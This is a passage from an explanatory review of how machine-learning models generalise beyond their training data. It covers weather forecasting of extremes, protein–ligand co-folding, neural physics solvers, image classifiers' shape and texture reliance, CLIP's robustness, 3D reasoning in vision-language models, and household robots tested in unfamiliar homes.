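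This is limited evidence of successful extrapolation, because only 28 cases exceeded the higher threshold. The ECMWF ensemble predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, and most of the learned models' advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On the 28 cases, WeatherNext 2's error score was 18 per cent worse than ECMWF's. The evidence is better for extreme cold, where all four learned ensembles also scored better than ECMWF on the cases that occurred. Results for wind were mixed.

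Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, reviewed 73 journal papers and concluded that physics-based models are still better at forecasting record-breaking weather. They left out preprints, and almost all the tests on record-breaking weather they reviewed used models that give a single forecast, so their conclusion doesn't conflict much with newer ensemble results.

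### New to one place or new to the model?

Weather that breaks a local record may resemble weather from other regions in the training data. In 2024, a storm brought Dubai about twice as much rain as the regional maximum in the training data, and GraphCast forecast it up to eight days ahead. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) attribute this forecast to "translocation", which means applying what a model has learned from similar events in other regions, rather than to extrapolation to stronger events. Success on a local record is therefore weak evidence that a model could forecast an event stronger than any in its training data.

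Newer models predict the location of tropical cyclones better than their strength. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2 forecast location better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, but its peak winds were too weak. Its forecasts still matched stronger winds with lower pressures (rank correlation −0.83, compared with −0.88 in the operational analysis). So the network had learned something about storm structure, although a correlation can't show that the wind is right for a given pressure.

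The weak winds may come from the training data. ERA5 underestimates peak winds in cyclones, so training on more ERA5 storms would not correct the error. WeatherNext 2's wind speeds stayed close to ERA5's even after fine-tuning on the operational analysis, which has stronger winds.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on the rare typhoons that turned sharply.

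### Forecasting in a warmer climate

Few studies have directly tested learned models in a warmer climate. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues cite Rackow and colleagues, who found that short-term forecasts were relatively robust under climate change. A short forecast starts from the current weather, so the model receives the warmer temperatures as input and has to predict only a few days of change. Simulating decades of a warmer climate is harder because small errors have much longer to build up.

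One possible remedy is to train on simulations of warmer climates, but Messori and colleagues say this remains largely untested. Another is to create artificial extremes. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, made small changes to the initial weather around Hurricane Fiona until the storm in a weather model turned towards the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The altered storm's central pressure fell more than 20 hPa below Sandy's. They suggest training on such storms, which would help only if the model that generates them gets the physics right.

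Hybrid systems keep a physics-based component, so they don't have to learn every rule from examples. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, one team used Pangu-Weather's forecasts to set the conditions at the edges of a regional physics-based model. According to Messori and colleagues, this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5 days. They found that hybrids gave some of the largest and most consistent improvements, though mostly in today's climate.

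### Molecules that should no longer bind

Many drugs work by attaching to a pocket in a protein. A small molecule that binds this way is called a ligand. Older docking programs usually hold the protein rigid and search for a position where the ligand fits. Co-folding models, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, are trained on experimentally measured structures and predict the protein's shape and the ligand's position together.

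AlphaFold 3 predicted the ligand's position to within 2 ångströms (0.2 nanometres) in 80.5 per cent of cases on a standard benchmark, according to *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery*. But the benchmark may contain complexes similar to those in the training data, so we can't tell from this figure alone whether the model has learned why molecules bind.

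Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested co-folding models by changing the amino acids that line a protein's binding site. Such changes can remove the attractions that hold a ligand or leave no room for it. The models often still placed the ligand in a site where it should no longer bind. The researchers take this as a sign of possible overfitting, or learning details of the training examples that do not carry over to new cases.

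This is fairly good evidence that the model is missing a rule, because the protein and ligand were familiar and only the forces between them had changed. However, a co-folding model has to put the ligand somewhere, even if the correct answer is that it does not bind. Its training structures also mostly show successful binding, so it has few examples of failed binding to learn from.

*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* gives more weight to the shortage of examples. It reports that current models' accuracy correlates strongly with how similar a new complex is to their training data. When a prediction was wrong, the model had either failed to generate the correct position or ranked another one above it. Better ranking alone would therefore fix some of the errors.

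Training the models on pairs of proteins and molecules that do not bind would help to separate the two explanations. If the models then handled altered pockets in unfamiliar proteins, they had probably just lacked such examples. If they improved only on proteins similar to the new examples, they would still not have learned the rule for binding.

A model with imperfect predictions can still be useful. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* gives the example of AlphaFold2, an earlier model that predicts only the protein's structure. Ligand positions predicted from its structures were less accurate than those predicted from experimental structures, but searches for new ligands worked about equally well with either.

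### Simulated flows

Shortages of examples are easier to fix in simulations, because researchers can generate as many as their computing resources allow. Physics foundation models are networks trained on simulations of several kinds of physical system and meant to forecast many others. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five designs on eight kinds of dynamics. It used three mixtures of training data and 25 test regimes, which varied the scale of the dynamics and the complexity of the starting conditions.

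The models generalised in some regimes but not others. Better training mixtures only partly reduced this unevenness, and neither pretraining nor larger models reliably removed it. This suggests that more examples alone are not enough, although no mixture can cover every regime.

In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald looked for physical rules inside one such model, Walrus. They split the internal values of one layer into more than 20,000 features and compared them across simulations of fluid layers sliding past each other. Some features played similar roles in several simulations, but only intermittently, and they did not correspond clearly to standard physical quantities. In some regimes, the model's output was too spread out or too concentrated. Since they examined only one layer, the model may represent the physics elsewhere or in a form their method can't detect.

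Researchers can also supply the rule directly. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Neural Physics Solvers* (Wei, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called NOVA. For each new problem, NOVA keeps most of the network fixed and chooses the final layer's weights so that the output satisfies the governing equation as closely as possible. It needs no solved examples of the new problem.

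For example, suppose a network predicts the height of a ball thrown straight up on the Moon, and its final layer computes height as a + bt + ct², where t is time and a, b and c are adjustable weights. The law of motion requires the acceleration, 2c, to equal −1.62 m/s², so c is −0.81. If the ball leaves the ground at 3 m/s, a is 0 and b is 3. With these weights, the network gives the correct path without training on any lunar throw.

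If the earlier layers had not provided t², no choice of final weights would have worked. NOVA therefore also searches for network designs that provide suitable functions. It scores each design by its accuracy on validation problems after this adjustment. The designs with the lowest training error were usually not the best.

In one test, NOVA and two ordinary networks simulated two chemicals that react and spread. All the training simulations started from random patterns, and the new ones from geometric shapes. NOVA's typical error rose only from 0.0029 to 0.0046, while the ordinary networks' errors grew by orders of magnitude. Across all the problems, which included fluid flow and heat transfer, NOVA was 5 to 150 times as accurate as purely data-driven methods outside the training distribution.

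Supplying the equation reduced the error without new data, which is good evidence that the ordinary networks lacked the rule. But the method works only when someone knows the governing equation and can calculate how far a prediction departs from it. That is harder for weather, where even physics-based models must approximate processes smaller than their grid cells, such as the rising air in a thunderstorm.

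## Do image models learn the shape of objects or the look of their photographs?

NOVA builds governing equations into models of physical systems, but there is no such equation for recognising a chair, so an image classifier has to learn what chairs have in common from labelled photographs. A chair keeps its shape when someone turns it over, draws it or carries it into a garden, but the colours and patterns in the picture change. A classifier that had learned the shape should still recognise the chair in each case.

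### Rotated objects and fresh photographs

Photographers usually show objects upright and from the front. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, used computer models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as school buses, to test an ImageNet classifier on other poses. It was right 83 per cent of the time on typical views, but it recognised the median object only 3 per cent of the time in random positions. Many of these positions put the object far from the camera, where it looked small, so rotation doesn't account for the whole drop. But a turn of as little as 8 degrees could make the classifier misidentify an object it had recognised.

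ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, consists of real photographs of household objects. Paid participants took them with a mobile app that varied the background, rotation and viewpoint. Classifiers scored about 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) argues that the testers had given the classifiers whole cluttered scenes instead of the part containing the object. *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021) reports that cropping to the object removed much of the drop. It also cites evidence that networks can often name an object's category even when the object has been removed from the picture.

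The mildest change was a new set of photographs. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) introduced ImageNetV2, a test set made by repeating the procedure for ImageNet's original test set as closely as possible. Most classifiers' accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower on the new set, though people do about equally well on both. The ranking of the classifiers hardly changed.

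### Texture, shape and shortcuts

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) proposed in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* that such failures arise because networks rely more on texture than on shape. They made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface pattern of another. A standard ResNet-50 shown a cat with elephant skin gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64 per cent. People usually identified the objects by shape. When the researchers trained the same network on pictures with altered textures, it relied more on shape.

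Researchers summarise such tests with a score:

shape bias = answers matching the shape / (answers matching the shape + answers matching the texture)

If 20 of 100 answers match the shape, 30 match the texture and 50 match neither, the shape bias is 40 per cent, because the score excludes the 50 pictures on which the network recognised neither object. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) adds that the supposed texture often contains outlines of the object it came from, so an answer that counts as texture may depend partly on shape.

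In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that the borrowed texture also filled the background, which made it a stronger signal than the shape. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time. When they smoothed away texture, a standard ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, it kept 83 per cent. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up an object's parts, it kept 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

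They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outline of a wheel or an ear. The comparison with texture is less clear than it appears, because the two kinds of damage were not equally severe. By the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The 3 × 3 result is more informative because the network barely needed the parts to be in the right places, so it had not learned much about the shape of whole objects.

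This weakness depends on training as well as network design. With modern training methods, a ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent of its accuracy on the 6 × 6 grid. Reliance on texture also depends on the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that models for satellite images used texture more than models for everyday photographs did, and that models for medical images relied on colour.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed that many of deep learning's failures happen because networks learn shortcuts, which are rules that work on the usual tests but not in harder conditions. Texture, background or any other spurious cue can be a shortcut. The idea fits the failures on ObjectNet well but is less useful for ImageNetV2, because nobody deliberately changed any cue there.

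### Accuracy on the line

The stable ranking on ImageNetV2 was part of a wider pattern. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and plotted their accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data. They stretched both axes so that the step from 98 to 99 per cent was about 11 times as long as the step from 50 to 51. For many shifts, the points then fell almost exactly on a straight line. R² was 0.996 for 219 models tested on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and 0.984 for 162 models tested on satellite images from later years.

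Training longer, adding examples from the same source or using a larger model moved models along the same line relating accuracy on the original data to accuracy on the shifted data. Models usually did worse on the shifted data, by an amount that could be predicted from their accuracy on the original data.

On small pictures of animals and vehicles, even nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the labels of the most similar training examples, fell on the same line as deep networks. So we can't tell from a model's place on the line whether it has learned a rule or is copying stored examples.

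The pattern also has exceptions. Miller and colleagues tested classifiers that detect tumours in tissue samples on samples from a new hospital, where the staining and imaging differed. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on samples from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent (chance) to 95 per cent on those from the new one. The pattern also failed to hold for some artificial distortions, such as added noise. Similarly, D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of one network had nearly identical scores on ordinary pictures but different scores on pixelated ones.

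Because a generally better model usually does better on shifted data too, a higher score there doesn't mean that the model is less sensitive to the change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined

effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy predicted by the line

They compare two models, A and B. Suppose standard models with 80 per cent accuracy on familiar data get 68 per cent on the shifted data, and those with 90 per cent get 80 per cent.

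| Model | Familiar data | Shifted data | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 80% | −4 points |

Model B scores higher on the shifted data, but a standard model as good as B on familiar data would have scored higher still. B is still the better choice of the two models for the shifted data.

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which had some feature meant to make them robust. They compared each model's accuracy on changed images with the accuracy expected of a standard model that did equally well on ImageNet. Most of the features gave no advantage on natural changes, such as those in ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, even when they helped with artificial noise or blur. Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural changes, and the benefit was small. A network trained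 on a billion Instagram pictures scored 1.5 percentage points above the expected accuracy, but another trained on 300 million pictures collected by Google scored slightly below it, so a large training set was not enough.

### Why CLIP seemed to break the pattern

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, which learns from pictures on the web and the text that accompanies them. CLIP turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers, and training makes the lists closer when the picture and caption match than when they don't. To classify a picture, CLIP picks the class name whose list is closest to the picture's, so it needs no ImageNet labels.

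*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that OpenAI's CLIP reduced the gap between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on shifted ones by up to 75 per cent. CLIP's accuracy was about 6 points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet, compared with 12 points for most models trained on ImageNet. Fitting a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training set raised accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the shifted sets.

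CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways, so its robustness could have come from the captions, the training method or the pictures. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), Fang, Ilharco and colleagues separated these explanations by finding the original web captions for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with class labels. The captions made no difference to effective robustness.

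They also tried the reverse, using 15 million pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They first trained a network on the pictures without any text, then assigned labels by searching the captions for class names and trained it further on these. Its accuracy was similar to that of a CLIP model trained on the same collection, although no part of the network processed language. Earlier work had ruled out the number of examples as the cause, since training on a random subset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness the same. The remaining explanation was the kinds of pictures in the training set.

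*Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports the same pattern across more models. CLIP models trained on large web collections were robust to changes from ImageNet, but those trained on captioned ImageNet pictures were not.

Training on a wide range of pictures might help because the network learns more general features, or because the "new" test pictures resemble some of the training pictures. OpenAI's researchers had found one sign of the second explanation. CLIP scored only 88 per cent on handwritten digits, which were almost absent from its training set, and did worse than a simple linear classifier working on raw pixels.

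### Training on photographs alone

Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues tested these explanations directly (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). From about 200 million web pictures, they labelled 19,000 by hand as photographs, renditions (such as drawings, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. A picture counted as a photograph if it had fine natural texture and as a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. They used these labels to train programs to sort the whole collection, and kept only pictures that the programs classified with about 98 per cent precision. This left 57 million photographs, called LAION-Natural, and 16 million renditions.

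They then trained CLIP models from scratch on training sets of equal size. After also removing misplaced pictures from the test sets, they tested the models on photographs and renditions of familiar kinds of object.

| 57 million training pictures | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs, 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
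| Random sample of the web pictures | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The model trained only on photographs was the best of the three on photographs, but it was less than half as accurate as the others on renditions. Larger training sets improved both this model and one trained on an equally large random sample. But from 4 million to 57 million pictures, the photograph-only model stayed around 40 per cent as accurate as the other on most kinds of rendition.

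In an earlier study, some of the same researchers had removed close copies of the test pictures from CLIP's training data, and the model still did well. This seemed to contradict the newer result. But the new sorting programs showed that at least 6.4 per cent of the remaining pictures were renditions, so CLIP had still trained on millions of other drawings.

This is strong evidence that much of CLIP's success on drawings came from drawings in its training data. The photograph-only model may still have learned something about shape. Its accuracy of 17.8 per cent is far above guessing on tests with hundreds of classes. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions, so some of what they had learned carried over. A line drawing lacks colour and shading as well as texture, so a network that used shape but had learned it from shaded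 surfaces could also fail on it.

All of these CLIP models had the same, relatively small design, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not test larger training sets or other network designs and sizes. They expect the result to hold for larger training sets because the gap was steady from 4 million to 57 million pictures. They also expect it to hold for other designs and sizes because earlier studies, including the one by Fang and colleagues, found that robustness depends mainly on the training data.

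### Can training discard a spurious cue?

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes a way to make a network reject spurious cues by training it on data from several environments, such as photographs from different countries. The method splits a network into a part Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a final step w, which turns the features into an answer. Write Rₑ for the average error in environment e. The objective is to

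minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), provided that w is the best final step for Φ in every environment

The condition should exclude spurious cues, because the best way to use such a cue differs between environments. The paper's test case uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The network classifies each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), but a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so the digit's shape agrees with the label 75 per cent of the time. Colour agrees with the label 90 per cent of the time in one training environment, 80 per cent in another and 10 per cent in the test.

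If we write the label and each cue as +1 or −1, the prediction with the lowest squared error is the cue multiplied by its rate of agreement minus its rate of disagreement:

| Environment | Best multiplier for colour | Best multiplier for shape |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 90% colour agreement | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Training, 80% colour agreement | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Test, 10% colour agreement | −0.8 | 0.5 |

The condition rules out colour, because no single multiplier for colour is best in both training environments, but shape satisfies it. Plain training, which lacks the condition, favours colour because it gives the right answer 85 per cent of the time on average across the two training environments. In the test, a model that uses only colour is right 10 per cent of the time, and one that uses only shape is right 75 per cent.

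Checking the condition exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for every environment at every step. The practical version instead adds a penalty,

λ Σₑ ‖∇_w Rₑ(w·Φ)‖² at w = 1

which is zero only if scaling the network's output slightly up or down would not reduce the error in any environment. If a network predicts 0.7 times the colour as a compromise, scaling up would help in the 90 per cent environment and scaling down would help in the 80 per cent one, so it pays a penalty. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts.

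In wider tests, the specialised methods did no better than carefully tuned plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared the methods under the same conditions on DomainBed, a test they built from seven collections of pictures, each covering several environments. In a later comparison on five of the collections, in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), plain training averaged 63.3 per cent accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 61.6 per cent.

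Choosing λ is part of the difficulty. A developer without pictures from the new environment has to choose it using held-out pictures from the old ones, where models that use colour score higher. That favours a λ close to zero, which is nearly the same as plain training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for making such choices is incomplete.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reduced the coloured digits to two yes-or-no inputs, one for shape and one for colour, and showed that even then the penalty used in the practical version of invariant risk minimisation can fail to pick out the stable cue. In *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022), invariant risk minimisation scored 21.5 per cent on the coloured digits when the colour cue reversed, about the same as plain training at 21.1 per cent. A new method proposed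 in that paper reached 59.9 per cent, but digits with one artificial cue are much simpler than photographs, in which nobody can list all the cues.

### Building in a symmetry

A designer who knows that some change should not matter can build this into the network. A network f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

so transforming the input transforms the output in the same way. A network that outlines objects should behave like this when someone rotates the picture, because the outlines should rotate too. For a class label, the requirement is f(g·x) = f(x), which is called invariance, since a rotated chair is still a chair.

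Running a classifier on all four rotations of a picture and averaging the outputs makes the result exactly invariant to quarter-turns. Rotating the picture by 90 degrees only changes the order of the four runs, so the average stays the same. This holds for every picture, including ones unlike any in the training data. The averaged prediction can still be wrong. If it labels an upright chair as a table, it will label the rotated chair as a table too.

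The thrown ball also has a symmetry. Multiplying its speed by c multiplies the distance by c². A network with this property built in could extrapolate far beyond its training speeds. From a single accurate throw at 4 m/s, which lands at 1.63 m, it would correctly predict that a throw at 10 m/s lands at 1.63 × 2.5² = 10.2 m. The same network would still be wrong on the Moon, because the symmetry doesn't account for a change in gravity.

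Most changes to a photograph are not symmetries of the picture. Turning a chair away from the camera reveals surfaces that the first photograph did not contain, so no rearrangement of pixels can produce the new view. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, cite tests in which networks trained on rotated pictures coped well with flat rotations but still had trouble when objects turned in depth. Networks whose inputs are three-dimensional coordinates, such as the positions of a molecule's atoms, can have an exact symmetry under rotation in depth, but this symmetry would not help with an altered binding pocket, which is a different molecule rather than the same one rotated.

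A designer can also choose the wrong symmetry. For example, a classifier that gives the same answer when an image is rotated 180 degrees cannot tell a 6 from a 9.

Alcorn and colleagues added the poses that had fooled their network to its training data, but this did not help much with other objects of the same class. A network trained on one school bus in strange positions could still fail on a different school bus.

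### Unusual poses since 2024

Image models have become much better at recognising rotated objects since 2018. Ollikka and colleagues showed people and networks 51 kinds of object, upright and in unusual poses, and asked them to choose between two names for each. The people could look at each picture either for as long as they liked or for 40 milliseconds.

| Viewer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
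| People, unlimited time | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The test was somewhat unfair to networks. The researchers had chosen nearly half of the unusual poses because another network, EfficientNet, got them wrong, and each time they used its wrong answer as the incorrect option. On the poses that EfficientNet got right, the five vision networks averaged 80 per cent.

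Gemini recognised objects in strange poses nearly as well as people did, so at least one network can do this. Google has not published the training data, so the model may have learned about three-dimensional shape or may have trained on many pictures of objects in strange poses. The results for CLIP on drawings make the second explanation plausible.

Other views are hard because they show too little of the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP on views of household products. CLIP's five best guesses included the right category for 69 per cent of ordinary views, 43 per cent of uncommon views and 3 per cent of "accidental" views, such as a painting seen exactly edge-on. An edge-on painting looks like a thin line, so the last figure is weak evidence of what CLIP had learned.

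The training method also matters. In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025), the features of DINOv3, which was trained on pictures without captions, were the most stable across viewpoints, while SigLIP2, a relative of CLIP, did much worse.

### Measuring and imagining three-dimensional shape

Working out how far an object has turned requires more knowledge of its geometry than naming it does. In *Rotated, but How Far?*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (October 2026) gave 12 vision-language models pairs of photographs of 73 objects on a turntable. GPT-5.4 did best overall.

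| Question | GPT-5.4 | People | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the object rotate? | 97.9% | 100% | 50% |
| Was the rotation small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% | 33.3% |
| Was it below, equal to or above 90 degrees? | 40.3% | 93.3% | 33.3% |
| Which of nine angles was it? | 34.6% | 56.5% | 11.1% |

Estimating the size of a rotation requires some idea of the object's shape, whereas detecting one only requires noticing that two pictures differ. Wang and colleagues examined three open models closely and found that at least 92 per cent of their answers about exact angles were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The models gave these answers just as often without the pictures. When people made errors, they usually chose a nearby angle, such as 45 degrees instead of 30.

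The models' internal values contained some information about the geometry that the models did not fully use, as with the orbit network and gravitational force. Linear probes could tell small, medium and large rotations apart better than the models could, though far from perfectly. Wang and colleagues trained a small add-on to read this information and give it to the model as text, and average accuracy across their eight tasks rose by 8 to 13 points.

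*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) found the same gap between internal values and answers in a test with coloured blocks. Models were given two opposite views of an object made of 10 to 15 blocks and had to count the blocks of each colour. People got every count right 93.3 per cent of the time, while the best of the 16 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 7.2 per cent of the time. Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0 per cent, but a probe on the values passed to its language component recovered the exact counts for 65.0 per cent of the objects. With the same blocks laid out as flat tiles, the model's own score rose to 52.4 per cent, so counting alone was not the main difficulty.

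The best models did better than people at judging whether an object would fit in a box and whether it had a column above a given height. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on 800 examples raised its score for counting colours to 68.6 per cent, but the fine-tuned model identified the most common colours from the pictures only 35.0 per cent of the time. Given its own counts as text, it scored 74.2 per cent. It had learned to produce the counts but not to use them to answer a closely related question from the pictures.

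Models also have trouble predicting how something looks from a view they have not been given. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) tested vision-language models on pictures that can be read differently upside down. The models could recognise the rotated picture when they saw it, but often could not predict it from the upright one. In *SpatialSkill* (2026), the best model scored 51.9 per cent on questions that required taking another viewpoint, while people scored 87.4 per cent. The gap was only about 5 points on questions that depended more on general knowledge.

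These scores are rising, and some will soon be out of date. *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 50 per cent on one test of spatial imagery, compared with 36 per cent for the best model in the original study and about 79 per cent for people. None of these tests included the strongest models of late 2026. A high score from a newer model would be better evidence of geometric knowledge if the model also answered related questions consistently and did worse when testers removed the pictures.

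## Can a robot work in a home it has never entered?

A household robot that mistakes a chair for a table may knock the chair over and then have to carry on in a changed room, whereas an image classifier that makes the same mistake only gives one wrong answer. The robot also has to move correctly among furniture, floors and belongings that differ from one home to the next. *π0.5* (2025), a paper by the robotics company Physical Intelligence about its model of the same name, explains that most commercial robots avoid this problem because they work in factories or warehouses, where the layout and the objects are known in advance.

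### From demonstrations to movements

Many recent household robots use a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already learned to connect pictures with words, and train it further on demonstrations. To record a demonstration, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer saves the camera images and the movements.

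This training produces a policy, the learned function that turns what a robot observes into its next actions. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues, in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a paper for a 2026 robotics conference, write the policy as

π(aₜ, …, aₜ₊H | oₜ, lₜ)

where oₜ is what the cameras show at time t, lₜ is the instruction, and aₜ to aₜ₊H are the movements to make next. The usual training method, behaviour cloning, adjusts the network until its movements match those in the demonstrations. For the two-armed robots in this study, each step takes 16 numbers: six for the position and angle of each hand, one for each gripper, and two for the moving base.

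The network can output these numbers as tokens, as the orbit network did with coordinates. It can also start from random numbers and gradually adjust them until they form a plausible movement, much as a video model turns noise into a picture. π0.5 plans one second of movement at a time, divided into 50 steps.

Before each movement, π0.5 also generates an instruction for the next step. Given "clean the bedroom" and a picture of an unmade bed, it might generate "pick up the pillow", then use that instruction to choose the movement. It learns this from demonstrations in which people have labelled each step.

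Behaviour cloning can fail even in a familiar room. If the robot's hand ends up 2 cm from where the demonstrator put it, the next camera image differs slightly from every image in the training data. The next movement may then be a little less accurate, and the errors can accumulate, as they did when the orbit networks used their own predictions as inputs. In a new home, the camera images differ from the training data even before the robot makes an error.

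### A hundred training homes

Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on wheeled robots with arms, in homes that were not in the training data. The robots had to put dishes in the sink, make a bed or clear a bedroom floor. About 400 hours of the training data came from robots of the same kind. The company added data from fixed robots in many other homes and from other types of robot, as well as web pictures with captions and questions.

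Physical Intelligence also trained versions of the model that each left out one data source, to measure what that source contributed. In the out-of-distribution test, the robot had to move named objects into a drawer, including kinds of object that were not in the robot data. Success here means the share of steps the robot completed, such as putting an object in the right place.

| Training data | Success, in-distribution | Success, out-of-distribution |
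|---|---|---|
| Everything | 83% | 94% |
| No web data | 82% | 74% |
| No data from other types of robot | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The full model scored higher out-of-distribution than in-distribution, so the two tests were not equally hard, and figures are better compared within a column. Web data made almost no difference to the in-distribution score but added 20 points out-of-distribution. Pictures from the web contain no robot movements, so they probably helped the robot work out which object the instruction referred to. In line with this, the robot acted on the right instruction 94 per cent of the time with web data and 80 per cent without.

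Data from fixed robots in other homes mattered most. But removing those data reduced both the number of homes and the number of demonstrations, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two made the difference.

In a separate experiment, Physical Intelligence varied the number of homes and other places in the mobile robots' training data and compared the results with those of a model that had also trained in the test homes. Performance rose steadily with the number of places, and with about 100 it was close to that of the comparison model. At that point Δ, the extra error caused by moving to a new setting, was small for these tasks. π0.5 still often chose the wrong step or made the wrong movement, but it would probably have made most of these mistakes even after training in the test homes.

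Every version in this experiment also learned from the other sources, so data from a hundred homes might not be enough on its own. The company ran the tests itself and chose the tasks.

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to visit more homes or record more demonstrations in each. More demonstrations in one kitchen should eventually stop improving a robot's performance in other kitchens. Generalist AI, another robotics company, reports in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* that the quality and diversity of data matter more than the amount. Its published comparison gives this claim only modest support, because models trained on eight different datasets had prediction errors within 4 per cent of one another on the tasks meant to test generalisation.

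### Thirty rented homes

In September 2026 the American company Figure published a larger test of robots in unfamiliar homes. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent its humanoid robot, Figure 03, to tidy up toys, fold towels and make beds. The robot ran on a new model, Helix 2.5. Figure collected no training data in the 30 homes, whereas it had trained the previous version, Helix 02, on data from the places where the robot would work.

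Figure trained Helix 2.5 from random weights instead of starting from a vision-language model. It pretrained the network on Index, its collection of videos of people doing everyday tasks. It then fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the three tasks, using data from places other than the 30 homes. It used each copy unchanged in all 30.

"Zero-shot" here therefore means doing familiar tasks in new homes with new objects. According to PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a Korean summary of Figure's results, an AI model and then human reviewers checked that the test toys, towels and bedding did not appear in the data for the three tasks. The beds and sofas belonged to the homes. Before each trial, people scattered the toys, dropped the towels in a heap or messed up the bed, in no fixed arrangement.

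Figure also tested a policy with the same design and the same task data but no pretraining on Index.

| Task | Requirement for success | With Index | Without Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the bed | Both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet in place, duvet flat | 94 of 140 (67%) | 16 of 140 (11%) |
| Fold towels | All four towels folded and in a basket | 87 of 140 (62%) | 12 of 140 (9%) |
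| Tidy toys | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 56 of 140 (40%) | 7 of 140 (5%) |
| All tasks | | 237 of 420 (56%) | 35 of 420 (8%) |

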